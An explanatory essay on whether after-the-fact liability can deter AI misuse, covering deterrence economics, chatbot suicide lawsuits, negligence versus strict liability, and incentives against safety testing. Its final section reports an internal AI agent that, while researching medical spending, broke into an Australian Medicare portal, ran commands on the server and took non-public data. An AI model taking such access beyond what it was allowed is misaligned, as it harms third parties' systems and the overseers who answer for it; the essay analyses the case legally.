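# Irreversible harms and the limits of punishing AI misuse after the fact

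## How punishment after the fact is meant to prevent harm

Criminal law and civil liability work mainly after the fact (ex post). A prosecutor brings charges once a crime has occurred, and a person sues once they have been injured. Controls before the fact (ex ante), such as licences, safety tests and limits on who may obtain something dangerous, apply whether or not anything has gone wrong.

AI misuse is the use of an AI system to cause harm, for instance to defraud people, break into computers or plan an attack. A common argument against licensing or testing AI systems in advance is that existing law already punishes the people who misuse them. Whether that is enough depends on how punishment prevents harm. A prison term or a damages award cannot stop the event that led to it. Prison does keep the offender from committing crimes outside for a while, which criminologists call incapacitation,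 but otherwise punishment prevents harm through deterrence, in which people avoid an act because they expect a penalty. When a harm is irreversible, meaning that no later payment, repair or change of policy can undo it, compensation can repair little, so protection depends mostly on deterrence.

### The legal routes and the people they reach

The law can penalise harm in three ways. The state can prosecute a person or company for a crime. It must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and, for most serious offences, must also show a guilty state of mind, such as intent or recklessness. The victim can sue to enforce tort liability, the civil duty to pay for harm wrongfully caused to someone else, and needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. The claim is usually negligence, which makes defendants liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. For a few especially dangerous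 activities, such as using explosives, courts apply strict liability, which makes defendants pay however careful they were. Finally, a regulator can fine a company for breaking a rule, even if no victim is willing to sue.

A misuse of an AI system may involve up to four parties. The user gives the model instructions, the deployer builds it into a service, and the developer trains it. The deployer and developer are often the same company. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can log what users do and block them. But anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it out of the developer's sight. The fourth party is the publisher of those weights, normally the developer but sometimes someone else who has modified the model and posted a new version.

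In this chain, the party that intends the harm tends not to be the one with money to compensate the victim. Prosecutors go after the user, who meant the harm but may be anonymous, abroad or penniless. Developers and large deployers are easier to find and better able to pay, but they did not commit the act, so a claimant must show that they owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused the loss. Courts have traditionally hesitated to make one party pay for another's deliberate crime, though they sometimes do so where the crime was foreseeable and the defendant was well placed to prevent it. For example, when a fraudster clones a finance director's voice to order a bank transfer, the police look for the fraudster, while the company's lawyers consider a claim against the voice service.

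### Becker: crime as a gamble

The theory of deterrence goes back to Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, who held that punishment deters better the more certain, severe and swift it is. The economist Gary Becker turned this idea into a model of choice in his essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968). He set aside special theories of the criminal mind and assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds the utility they could get by spending the same time and resources on something else.

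Let Y be the offender's income from the offence, f the punishment expressed in money, and q the chance of conviction. The expected utility of offending is then

q × U(Y − f) + (1 − q) × U(Y),

where U converts money into satisfaction. For a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average outcome, this comes down to Y − qf. The product qf is the expected sanction: the penalty multiplied by the chance of actually bearing it. A thief who stands to gain $5,000 and faces a 10% chance of a $40,000 penalty has an expected sanction of $4,000, and steals. Raising the chance of conviction to 15% deters the thief, since the expected sanction is now $6,000. So does leaving the chance alone and raising the penalty to $60,000.

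Catching offenders takes police, courts and laboratories, while a fine only transfers money. Becker therefore concluded that if offenders were risk neutral, society would lose least by letting the chance of conviction fall almost to zero and raising the punishment to match. In practice, this policy is limited because offenders can't pay more than they own. Becker also sought to minimize the total of the damage from offences, the cost of catching offenders and the cost of punishing them, rather than to eliminate crime. Some offences would therefore remain, because preventing them would cost more than the damage they cause.

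Contrary to the risk-neutral account, people with experience of the courts believed that certainty of punishment mattered more than severity, and the early American crime statistics that Becker cited mostly supported them. Becker reconciled this with the model by comparing how equal proportional rises in the probability of punishment, q, and the penalty, f, affect the offender's expected utility. A one per cent rise in q lowers it by an amount proportional to q[U(Y) − U(Y − f)], and a one per cent rise in f lowers it by an amount proportional to q × f × U′(Y − f), where U′(Y − f) is the value of one more dollar to somebody who has already paid the penalty. People who dislike risk feel the last dollar of a punishment most, so severity would deter them more. Certainty can matter more only if offenders prefer risk, and Becker concluded that on the whole they do, at least over the range of punishments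 in use.

The certainty of punishment can deter more than its severity even if offenders don't enjoy risk. The criminologist Daniel Nagin pointed out in *Deterrence* that arrest has consequences no statute lists, such as the censure of friends and family and the loss of a job or standing. These follow from getting caught and depend much less on the sentence. Suppose they amount to a loss of $30,000 and the formal penalty is $10,000. Doubling the chance of getting caught would then raise the offender's expected loss four times as much as doubling the formal penalty, because it affects the full $40,000.

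### Shavell: the price of carelessness

Becker's offender chooses to do wrong. Many of the parties around an AI system, developers and deployers above all, would cause harm through too little care, and the standard model for them comes from the Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, wrote x for what a party spends on care and p(x) for the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, though each further dollar buys a smaller reduction. If an accident causes a loss of L, the total expected cost to society is

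x + p(x)L,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. The best level of care is the one that makes this sum smallest.

Under strict liability, a party pays for its own care and, when an accident happens, for the whole loss. Its expected cost is therefore the same as society's, x + p(x)L, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident and L is the loss. The party then chooses the level of care that is best for society without an order from the state. Under negligence, the court sets the standard of reasonable care at that same level, and a party that meets the standard pays nothing for accidents. Spending more than the standard would be a waste. Spending less would make the party liable, and its expected cost would be x + p(x)L, which by definition is lowest at the best level of care.

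Strict liability requires a court to observe only the harm, while negligence also requires it to establish what the best precautions would have been and what the defendant did. A mistake on either point distorts the incentive to take care. If courts sometimes find careful defendants negligent, some potential defendants will take excessive precautions to avoid liability.

A negligence rule also leaves the amount of risky activity uncontrolled. Suppose an operation is worth $2.50 to a firm, proper care costs the firm $2 each time, and the remaining expected harm is $1. Under negligence, a careful firm goes ahead and gains 50 cents while society loses 50 cents. Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay for that harm too, so it would stop. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) gives research and development as an example of conduct that courts would find hard to include in a standard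 of care. Under negligence, a developer that followed every accepted safety practice could therefore keep releasing risky models without paying for the remaining harm.

### A worked example and the damages multiplier

Suppose a deployer could add a filter that blocks one known kind of misuse. The filter costs $500,000 and removes a 10% chance of a $10 million harm. The expected harm is $1 million, so society gains $500,000 on average if the deployer adds the filter.

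Suppose a $500,000 safeguard would remove a 10% chance of $10 million in harm. A company that is certain to be held liable if the harm occurs will buy the safeguard, since its expected liability without it is $1 million. But if courts would hold the company liable in only 30% of cases, because victims often cannot trace the harm to its source, its expected liability falls to 10% × 30% × $10 million, or $300,000. The company will no longer buy the safeguard, although the danger is the same. If damages equal the harm, the company saves money by buying the safeguard only when its chance of being held liable is above 50%.

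The textbook remedy is to raise damages to offset the chance that the injurer escapes liability. Shavell's rule is to multiply the harm by 1/q, where q is the probability of liability. If q is 0.3, the multiplier is about 3.3, so damages for a $10 million harm rise to about $33.3 million and the expected liability returns to $1 million.

| Chance of liability after harm | Damages the company would pay | Expected liability | Does it buy the $500,000 precaution? |
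|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 million | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| 50% | $10 million | $500,000 | Indifferent |
| 30% | $10 million | $300,000 | No |
| 30% | $33.3 million | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| 30% | $12 million (all it owns) | $360,000 | No |

In the bottom row, where the chance of liability is 30%, the precaution pays for itself only if the company stands to lose at least $16.7 million. A company worth less than that will not buy it, however much a court could award. Such a company is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full sum it owes.

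Punitive damages are damages above the victim's loss, which courts award to punish and deter. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argued that for the purpose of deterrence courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. American courts instead consider how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is. By Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, courts should ordinarily apply no multiplier to an outrageous act that everyone was bound to discover, but should set total damages at ten times the harm for a quiet leak that investigators trace one time in ten. They did allow a separate reason for punitive damages, which is to strip people of the gains they take from malicious acts. They also doubted that punitive damages against companies punish the right people, since shareholders and customers often pay while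 the culpable employees do not.

The multiplier is also less exact than it looks. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, observed that better behaviour usually lowers a defendant's chance of punishment as well as the chance of harm, so it matters whether courts calculate the multiplier for each defendant or use an average for all of them. For example, a firm might halve its accident risk from 10% to 5%, while its better record-keeping and conduct also cut its chance of liability after an accident from 30% to 20%. With an average multiplier of four, damages for a $10 million harm are $40 million, so the firm's expected liability falls from $1.2 million to $400,000. The firm would overspend on care because it saves $800,000 in liability from an improvement worth $500,000 to society. Craswell concluded that with an average multiplier the best penalty is usually lower than the simple formula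 gives, or at most equal to it. With one fixed fine for everybody, it could be higher or lower.

A court applying any of these versions needs an estimate of q, the share of all harms, including those never traced to a defendant, that end in liability. Insurers have decades of records on car accidents, but for a new kind of misuse there may be no past cases to count.

The chance of liability also depends on whether victims find it worthwhile to sue. Shavell estimates that the administrative costs of the liability system average a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. People sue when they expect to recover more than the suit costs them, and they have no reason to consider whether it would deter others. If a harm is smaller than the cost of suing over it, no suit follows, and liability gives the injurer no reason to spend even one per cent of the harm on preventing it. Many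 small harms of this kind can add up to a large loss for which no injurer pays.

### Four factors for choosing between liability and regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) set out four considerations for deciding whether a society does better to let people sue after harm or to impose safety rules in advance.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the party creating the risk, which is sensible when that party understands the risk better than an official would, as with most everyday hazards. Regulators have the advantage when learning about a danger takes research or secret information that private parties lack or will not pay for. An AI developer ordinarily knows more about its own model than a government does, but a government's weapons scientists may know better which biological instructions are dangerous.

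Limited ability to pay is one reason to favour regulation. Damages beyond a party's assets do not deter it any further, as the example showed, whereas a safety rule applies to small and large companies alike. The chance of escaping suit is another reason, since harm may be spread too thinly for anyone to sue, or may appear after the evidence or the company has gone.

Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because the state and the parties spend money on a case only after harm has occurred. A regulator has to inspect everyone, including the great majority who would never have hurt anyone.

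Shavell found that practice broadly follows these lines, with lawsuits handling ordinary accidents and regulation directly governing activities that threaten health or the environment on a large scale. For a single activity, some of the factors can favor lawsuits and others regulation, and a state can use both together.

### What research on criminal deterrence has found

For some decades, researchers used poor methods to test how closely real offenders match the models. In the 1960s and 1970s, they compared American states' crime rates with the ratio of prison admissions to reported crimes and the median time prisoners served. Nagin describes two problems with these studies. A lower crime rate might reflect incapacitation rather than fear of punishment, because prisons hold offenders who would otherwise be committing crimes. Crime also influences punishment, which makes cause and effect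 hard to separate. Studies from the 1990s followed states over time but mostly related crime to the number of prisoners per head, which mixes the certainty of punishment with its severity.

Governments also make the effect of punishment harder to measure by changing several things at once. If a state lengthens sentences and hires police in the same year, nobody can tell from crime totals which change mattered. For that reason, the three reviews that the blogger Scott Alexander compared in Astral Codex Ten's *Do longer prison sentences reduce crime?* all recommended experiments and quasi-experiments. In a quasi-experiment, an accident of law or history changes the penalty or the policing for some people but not for similar people.

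Nagin picks out five studies on the severity of punishment as convincing, including the following four. In California, Helland and Tabarrok compared people with two "strikes", who faced 25 years to life for a third conviction, with people tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offense. The group facing the long sentence had arrest rates about 20% lower, though the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crimes it averted would have. Raphael and Ludwig studied Project Exile in Richmond, Virginia, which moved gun cases to federal courts with much harsher sentences, and found no apparent deterrence. Lee and McCrary searched individual Florida crime histories for a sudden drop in offending at eighteen, when adult courts take over, but found only a tiny drop that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hjalmarsson found that young men estimated their chance of jail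 for car theft as 5.2 percentage points higher once they came of age, but there was no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing.

Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski ran the fifth study, a randomised trial with people who owed court fines. They found that the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail was a powerful reason to pay, an effect they called the "miracle of the cells". Nagin concludes from the five studies that some punishment deters far better than none, but that adding years to an already long sentence deters little more. Przybylski, Maki and colleagues (2022) reached a similar view in a review for an American think tank, *The Impact of Long Sentences on Public Safety*, which found that longer sentences have at best a modest general deterrent effect on violent crime.

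The evidence on the certainty of punishment comes largely from sudden changes in policing. In September 1944 German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force. Robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on police in the streets, changed less. In Washington, D.C., between 2002 and 2003, the terror alert level went up four times for reasons unrelated to ordinary crime. Police presence on the Mall reportedly rose by half each time, and crime there fell. In a randomised experiment, Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled patrols at some places with very high crime, which cut total crime calls by 6% to 13%. Braga reviewed nine experiments and quasi-experiments on concentrated patrols. Seven showed significant reductions in crime, and crime did not simply move to nearby areas.

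Economists agree with the criminologists that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to good legal jobs, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from the US Justice Department's research agency, the National Institute of Justice, makes the point more strongly, calling the certainty of being caught a "vastly" more powerful deterrent than the punishment.

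That sentence has become a slogan, but the studies behind it support a narrower claim. Before offenders can be punished, someone has to catch, charge, convict and sentence them, and Nagin stresses that nearly all the evidence concerns the first step. The police in these studies seem to prevent crime chiefly as sentinels, whose visible presence stops people from starting. The evidence that they deter crime by solving it afterwards is much weaker. Faster responses to emergency calls did not improve the chance of catching anyone, probably because most calls come well after the offender has left, and Nagin doubts that better detective work raises the chance of arrest much either. So the best evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime is about something close to control before the fact, and it gives only indirect support to a policy of tracing people after they have misused AI in an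 attack.

DNA registers come closer to that situation. A register makes offenders more likely to be identified later, but it doesn't put police on the street or stop a crime in progress. Przybylski and colleagues report recent studies in which people were less likely to reoffend when they knew that the authorities held their genetic data. The subjects were already in the system, though, and the reviewers warned that the finding may not apply to serious violent crime, more than half of which victims do not report.

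The certainty of being caught deters people only if something unpleasant follows. Przybylski and colleagues describe a programme for more than 1,000 people on probation with drug or alcohol problems, which punished violations with swift, consistent and short jail terms. Courts revoked probation for 9% of participants, compared with 31% of a comparison group, and participants spent an average of 112 days in prison, compared with 303. The programme made punishment faster and more certain but less severe.

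A recent Australian study suggests that the threat of losing a licence can deter drivers whom a higher fine alone does not. On 1 July 2022 Queensland raised its speeding fines across the board. For drivers 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, it also raised the licence penalty from one point to three. Drivers who accumulate twelve points within three years can lose their licence. Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026), in *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, compared drivers caught by fixed cameras just before and just after that date. In the 11–12 km/h band, the share who offended again within a year fell by 4.6 percentage points, from a base of 34.8%. They found no comparable effect in the other bands, where only the fine went up. The drop cannot be attributed to the licence points alone, because the 11–12 km/h band also had the steepest proportional rise in the fine.

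The same reform gave drivers a reason to shift their penalties to someone else. In Queensland, a car's registered owner receives the penalty and can name another person as the driver. Mobile cameras often photograph cars from behind, and after the reform more owners caught by them in the 11–12 km/h band passed on their penalties. Gauriot and Wisniewska found no such increase for fixed cameras, which photograph the front. The mobile-camera result is the weaker of the two, since it missed conventional statistical significance in their preferred specification (p = 0.112), though it was significant in others. It still fits well with the theory that a higher penalty gives people more reason to avoid the blame.

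Deterrence depends on what people believe about punishment. A year after the Queensland reform, two-thirds of drivers in a government survey could not identify the new lowest speeding bracket. A review of perceived risk by the research firm NSI (2025) ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest influence on behaviour, followed by speed and then severity. Nagin is less sure about speed, which is hard to measure and could in theory either strengthen or weaken deterrence, since a person facing prison may prefer to get it over with. Beliefs about likelihood do have some basis in fact, but for many crimes the actual likelihood of punishment is low. According to *Increasing the Certainty of Punishment*, a 2026 brief from the American philanthropy Arnold Ventures, police clear 59% of US homicides and often under 15% of property crimes.

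Mears and Stafford (2025) argue in *Getting Deterrence Right* that researchers are wrong to study certainty by itself, as they usually do, because every punishment has some degree of certainty, severity and speed, and the effect of each may depend on the others. A harsher sentence may have no effect when the chance of capture is low but a considerable one when it is high. Potential offenders also weigh the rewards of crime and the drawbacks of obeying the law, which most studies leave out. Mears and Stafford conclude that it remains unclear under what conditions legal punishment deters crime. Their point about interaction is sound, and Becker's product of q and f already implies a version of it. It weakens the evidence from the police experiments less, because they show that crime falls when the risk of getting caught visibly rises, whatever the reason. The harder problem for AI misuse is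 that most of this research concerns street crime, and the Danish case suggests that offences committed out of sight may respond differently.

### The conditions the threat depends on

In both models the threat is a product of several terms, so it shrinks quickly as they fall. If investigators identify the offender in half of all cases, prosecutors bring charges in half of those, and courts convict in half of the cases charged, one harm in eight leads to a penalty. If any term is zero, the threat is zero, however large the others are. Five conditions have to hold for the threat to work.

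- **Someone can identify the offender.** A multiplier can make up for a low chance of being caught, provided that the chance is above zero and the court can estimate it. Anonymous use of a downloaded model may leave nothing to estimate.
- **The offender can bear the penalty.** A fine or an award stops working at the limit of the defendant's assets, and a prison term at the borders of the states willing to hand the person over.
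- **The offender responds to it.** That means knowing roughly what the penalty is, believing that it could happen, and caring about it more than about the gain. Becker's offender always does the sum. Someone who expects to die in the attack has left most of the penalties out of it.
- **A claimant or prosecutor can prove the harm and its cause.** Shavell gives the case of a district where a factory has polluted and people develop cancer. The factory ought to pay only for the cancers it caused, and the sick cannot easily show which those are.
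- **Someone is left to claim.** There must be a living victim, an heir or a public authority with a reason to act, and a court still able to hear them. In the sum x + p(x)L the loss L can grow without limit, and so can the care worth taking to avoid it. Liability follows L upward only while claimants and courts survive. Past that point a larger catastrophe means a smaller bill.

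## Companies that can be found and can pay

Punishment after the fact should work best against a large AI developer. A company such as OpenAI has a registered address, keeps records of what its users typed and its models answered, and can pay any ordinary award of damages. Its lawyers read court rulings and can tell managers what a careless release might cost. A suit over a death also brings bad publicity whether or not the plaintiff wins, which affects a company much as losing a job or standing affects Nagin's offenders. If liability cannot make such a company careful, it is unlikely to work on defendants who are poorer or harder to find.

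Until recently, even rich American software companies faced little risk of being held liable in court. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, explained why in an early 2025 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Most tort liability applies to physical harm, and plaintiffs find it hard to prove that an intangible product caused any. Lawyers have struggled to define reasonable care in writing software. Users also accept long contracts in which the developer disclaims all liability. In Becker's terms, q was close to zero. Ball thought this was already changing, and cited a suit against Snap in which plaintiffs blamed car crashes on a feature that displayed the user's speed.

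### The first chatbot suits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a federal court in Florida. The company runs Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14, after months of such conversations. The complaint alleged that the company designed its characters to pass for real people and to keep children talking, that the characters drew Sewell into sexual conversations, and that the app had no adequate response when he wrote about killing himself. Garcia also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired the founders back.

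The defendants argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument at such an early stage and let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product, subject to product liability claims, where the complaint attacked its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in the chats. Other developers could no longer assume that a court would dismiss a similar case at the start. But a judge deciding a motion to dismiss takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the ruling did not decide who was at fault. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app had caused the death.

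Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. Their complaint alleged that ChatGPT had given him information about methods, offered to help with a suicide note and discouraged him from confiding in his family. It also alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing into a week to launch the model, GPT-4o, ahead of a Google product. According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring software had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, and no one had stepped in. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It said that the chatbot had directed him to help more than a hundred times, and that he had broken the terms of use, which required a parent's consent and forbade bypassing the safeguards.

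Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists suits filed in Colorado in September 2025 and in California that November among the first major batch of tort cases about general-purpose models. Texas has since sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's consumer-protection and child-safety laws.

In both the Garcia and the Raine suits, the person who died was the model's user. If a user harms someone else with a model, a claim against the developer is harder because the direct cause of the injury is another person's deliberate crime. These two suits are therefore about as favourable to claimants as any AI liability cases so far, yet OpenAI's defence in Raine was partly that the user had misused the product.

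### What the timing of the safeguards can show

Both companies changed their products soon after the suits.

| Date | Suit | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character Technologies | Within days, announces changes to its models for minors, a notice after an hour of use and a clearer warning that characters are not people |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character Technologies | Within days, announces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls |
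| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | Announces parental controls a week later and launches them at the end of September |
| September 2025 | More families sue Character Technologies | In late October, announces that it will end open-ended chat for under-18s from 25 November |

We would expect this pattern if deterrence worked, but the dates can't establish that the suits caused the changes. A company cannot build a new safety feature in two or three days, so some of the work must have started earlier, perhaps because the companies knew of the deaths or expected to be sued. Character Technologies said it had been investing in safety for the previous six months. The suits could still have determined when the features came out, or how much the company was willing to lose by releasing them.

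The companies also faced other pressures around this time. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, ordered seven companies to provide information on how their chatbots affect children. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to the Senate that month. In October California passed a law on companion chatbots. Senators introduced a bill to keep minors off them altogether the day before Character Technologies announced its ban. In August 2025 Meta, which neither family had sued, also restricted what its chatbots would discuss with teenagers, after a Reuters report on its internal rules angered senators. Either publicity and politics were enough to move Meta without a suit, or it feared being the next defendant, in which case liability was working as it should in theory.

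The order of events does show that the general threat of liability, which existed before either boy died, had not been enough to bring about these safeguards. This may reflect the weakness of the threat at the time more than a flaw in liability itself. Before the Garcia ruling, a developer's lawyers could reasonably have told it that such a suit would fail. A company that learns from the first cases that it can be sued will take more care afterwards, but that does not help the people harmed in the meantime. The law can improve in this way when harms strike one person at a time, but the process works much less well if the first case is itself a catastrophe.

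### Negligence or strict liability

The two suits relied largely on negligence and product liability, and lawyers disagree about whether that is the right basis. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). Training and releasing powerful models puts other people at risk. Economists call this a negative externality, and the textbook remedy is to make whoever creates the risk pay for it.

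Weil gives two reasons to think that negligence would do this badly. Courts would have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. Negligence also requires only established safety practices. Nobody yet knows how to build very capable systems that are reliably safe, so the most useful precautions have not been invented, and a company that can satisfy the court with existing methods has no legal reason to look for better ones.

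Shavell's distinction between care and the amount of activity adds a third reason, which is the centre of the dispute. Courts in negligence cases usually ask how the defendant carried out an activity. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding, and hardly ever whether the trip was worth making. In an AI case, they would ask whether the developer ran the usual tests and installed the usual filters, but would not examine the larger decision to build or release the model at all.

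Ramakrishnan answers that negligence can cover the decision to build or release, and that it accounts for the benefits to everyone else better than strict liability does. The law sometimes treats doing something at all as careless. For example, someone who drives while falling asleep is negligent however well they steer. Releasing a model suits this kind of inquiry better than ordinary driving does, because it is a single decision, made on a known date by identifiable people who have usually written down their reasons. The Raines already challenge such a decision in their complaint, but they object to OpenAI releasing GPT-4o that early and with that little testing, which is easier to argue than that OpenAI should never have released it.

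Strict liability can deter a release that would benefit society if the developer can't charge for all the benefits. Suppose a developer expects to earn $30 million from a model that will cause $50 million of harm, even with every sensible precaution. The model will also bring $40 million of benefits that the developer can't charge for, such as discoveries that other companies build on, so releasing it would give society a net gain of $20 million. Under strict liability, the developer would owe $50 million in damages and earn only $30 million, so it wouldn't release the model. Under negligence, a court that weighed all the harms and benefits would find the release reasonable, so the developer would go ahead.

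Now suppose the wider benefits are only $10 million, so society loses $10 million from the release. Strict liability still prevents the release, but negligence prevents it only if courts examine the decision to release. If they examine only the filters and tests, the developer releases the model and pays nothing.

Weil's reply to the first case is that if AI development benefits the public, governments should pay for those benefits directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes, rather than excuse developers from the harm they do. In the example, a $40 million subsidy together with strict liability leads the developer to release the model. The reply is sound in principle, but someone still has to put a figure on the public benefits. Either a government does it in advance or a jury does it years later, with an injured family in the courtroom, and neither looks well equipped. A negligence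 rule at least does not require a legislature to pass a subsidy before it can give the right result.

The two positions differ even less if courts adopt two changes that Ramakrishnan proposes. The first is a malfunction doctrine borrowed from product liability, under which a person hurt by an exploding bottle need not identify the flaw in the glass. If a model's behavior closely resembles an intentional tort or a crime, or plainly falls short of what people may expect of it, the claimant could reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The second would extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Many injuries from chatbots and software agents are economic or emotional, and ordinary negligence law often gives no remedy for them.

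Strict liability also loses much of its advantage once the possible harm exceeds what the company owns. Weil accepts this and would make up for it with punitive damages when a small harm shows that a much larger one was possible.

### Leaving it to contracts

In Hyperdimensional, Ball proposed instead that an AI company and a business customer agree in advance who pays for which harms, on terms that depend on the risk. A florist automating its paperwork might get generous cover, and a hospital much less. AI systems working for each side could negotiate the terms quickly and cheaply, and lawmakers could set minimum standards, as they do for insurance policies. In return for taking part, the developer would get a shield against tort suits.

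The proposal appeals to business customers because a contract entitles them to a definite payment if the model malfunctions, whereas a lawsuit means years of expense and an uncertain result. Cloud computing companies already cover their customers' losses from low-risk uses in this way. Ball also wanted developers to publish basic information about how they had trained and tested their models, because customers cannot price a risk they know nothing about.

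A reader objected, in a comment under the essay, that most of the argument over AI liability concerns people who never signed anything. A pedestrian or a hacked company has no contract with the developer, so the law must decide who bears the loss. If it shields the developer, the victim does, even though the developer could have prevented the harm far more cheaply. Ball suggested that contracts could include payments to third parties. But the two companies signing a contract have little reason to provide for a stranger who could not otherwise sue, so contracts work best when tort law still applies.

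The chatbot cases show a further limit of contracts, even between the parties to them. OpenAI relied on its terms of use against the Raines, whose son was 16, and American courts generally allow minors to back out of contracts. Ball did not offer contracts as an answer to catastrophic harm, and thought liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to guard against it, because managers tend to disregard such extreme costs.

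### Why a company might prefer not to know

Fear of liability can also make a solvent company less careful about studying its models' risks. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence as the main basis for suits, argues that the prospect of being sued will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing these risks. This is serious because the public relies heavily on developers to discover them.

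In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents. If a developer tested its model, found a danger and released the model anyway, the test report becomes the claimant's best evidence and may also support punitive damages. If the developer never ran the test, the claimant has to prove that the developer should have run it and show what it would have found.

Suppose an untested model will cause $20 million of harm, and claimants would win only 20% of cases because they can't show that the developer should have seen the danger. The developer's expected liability is $4 million. If it tests the model and makes some repairs, the harm falls by half to $10 million. But its own files now raise the claimants' chance of winning to 80%, so its expected liability doubles to $8 million, on top of the cost of the tests.

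Under strict liability, what the company knew no longer matters, but the company can still save money by not testing. Claimants must trace the harm to the model, and often they can do so only with the help of the developer's records. If claimants always won, testing would cut the company's bill from $20 million to $10 million. But if the records from testing raise their chance of success from 30% to 70%, the expected bill is $6 million without testing and $7 million with it. Ramakrishnan holds that no change to the liability rules would adequately deal with the problem, and concludes that a government body or neutral experts must check that developers are investigating properly.

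The Raine case shows how fear of lawsuits could lead a developer to test less. The 377 flagged messages are among the most damaging facts in the complaint, and they were flagged because OpenAI was monitoring for self-harm. A company that did no monitoring would have left the family with less evidence. This doesn't prove that any developer has cut back its testing for this reason, and direct evidence would be hard to get because there are no records of tests that were never run.

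Courts can partly address this problem by treating a failure to test as negligence in itself. This helps when the industry already knows which tests to run, as it now does for conversations about suicide. It helps much less when nobody has yet described the danger, because the claimant cannot point to a test the company should have run.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

So far the issue has been the companies' own choices, such as a design, a release or a missing safeguard. Criminal law has more difficulty when an AI system does something nobody intended. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian government portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

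Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI staff had asked the agent, an internal system without the public models' usual safeguards, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a different agency, it turned to the Medicare portal, found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. It also said there was no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

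Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI found it by searching back through billions of training and evaluation runs after its agents had attacked several outside platforms during tests in July. Its security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August, but the company did not report it until 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Government staff first saw the email the following afternoon. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate.

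A person who did the same thing would quite possibly have committed a crime. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) quotes Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, who named unauthorised access to restricted data as the relevant offence but did not say that anyone had committed it. Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, the physical part of the offence is causing unauthorised access to data protected by an access control system, and the mental part is intending to cause that access and knowing that it is unauthorised. The main American computer-crime statute similarly requires intentional access.

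Hattie pointed out that an AI agent cannot legally have intent or knowledge because it has no legal personality. A prosecutor therefore has to show that the company had them. Australian law attributes an employee's acts to the company, and attributes intent to the company if it authorised or permitted the offence, even tacitly or through a corporate culture that tolerated such conduct. Here, the employees who started the run intended the agent to collect information about medical spending, and nothing made public suggests that they intended it to break into a server.

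The prosecution's best argument would be that OpenAI knew what its agents were prone to do. But awareness of a risk normally amounts to recklessness, which is not enough for this offence, and the attacks that prompted the company's review came a month after the Medicare breach. The case would be stronger against a company whose agents did it again, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the company intended the breach, beyond knowing that such breaches sometimes happen. Hattie expected proof to be very difficult wherever an agent acts in ways that its operator did not direct or foresee.

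Those who wanted a prosecution argued mainly that OpenAI could easily have avoided the breach. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company", and that disconnecting the agent's computer from the internet would have been enough to prevent the breach. Dana McKay of RMIT University in Melbourne thought that letting the hack go unchallenged would set a poor precedent, as more such attacks were likely. She also objected to calling the behaviour "misaligned", because developers build these models to overcome obstacles. These are good arguments that OpenAI was careless, but they do little to prove intent, which the existing offence requires.

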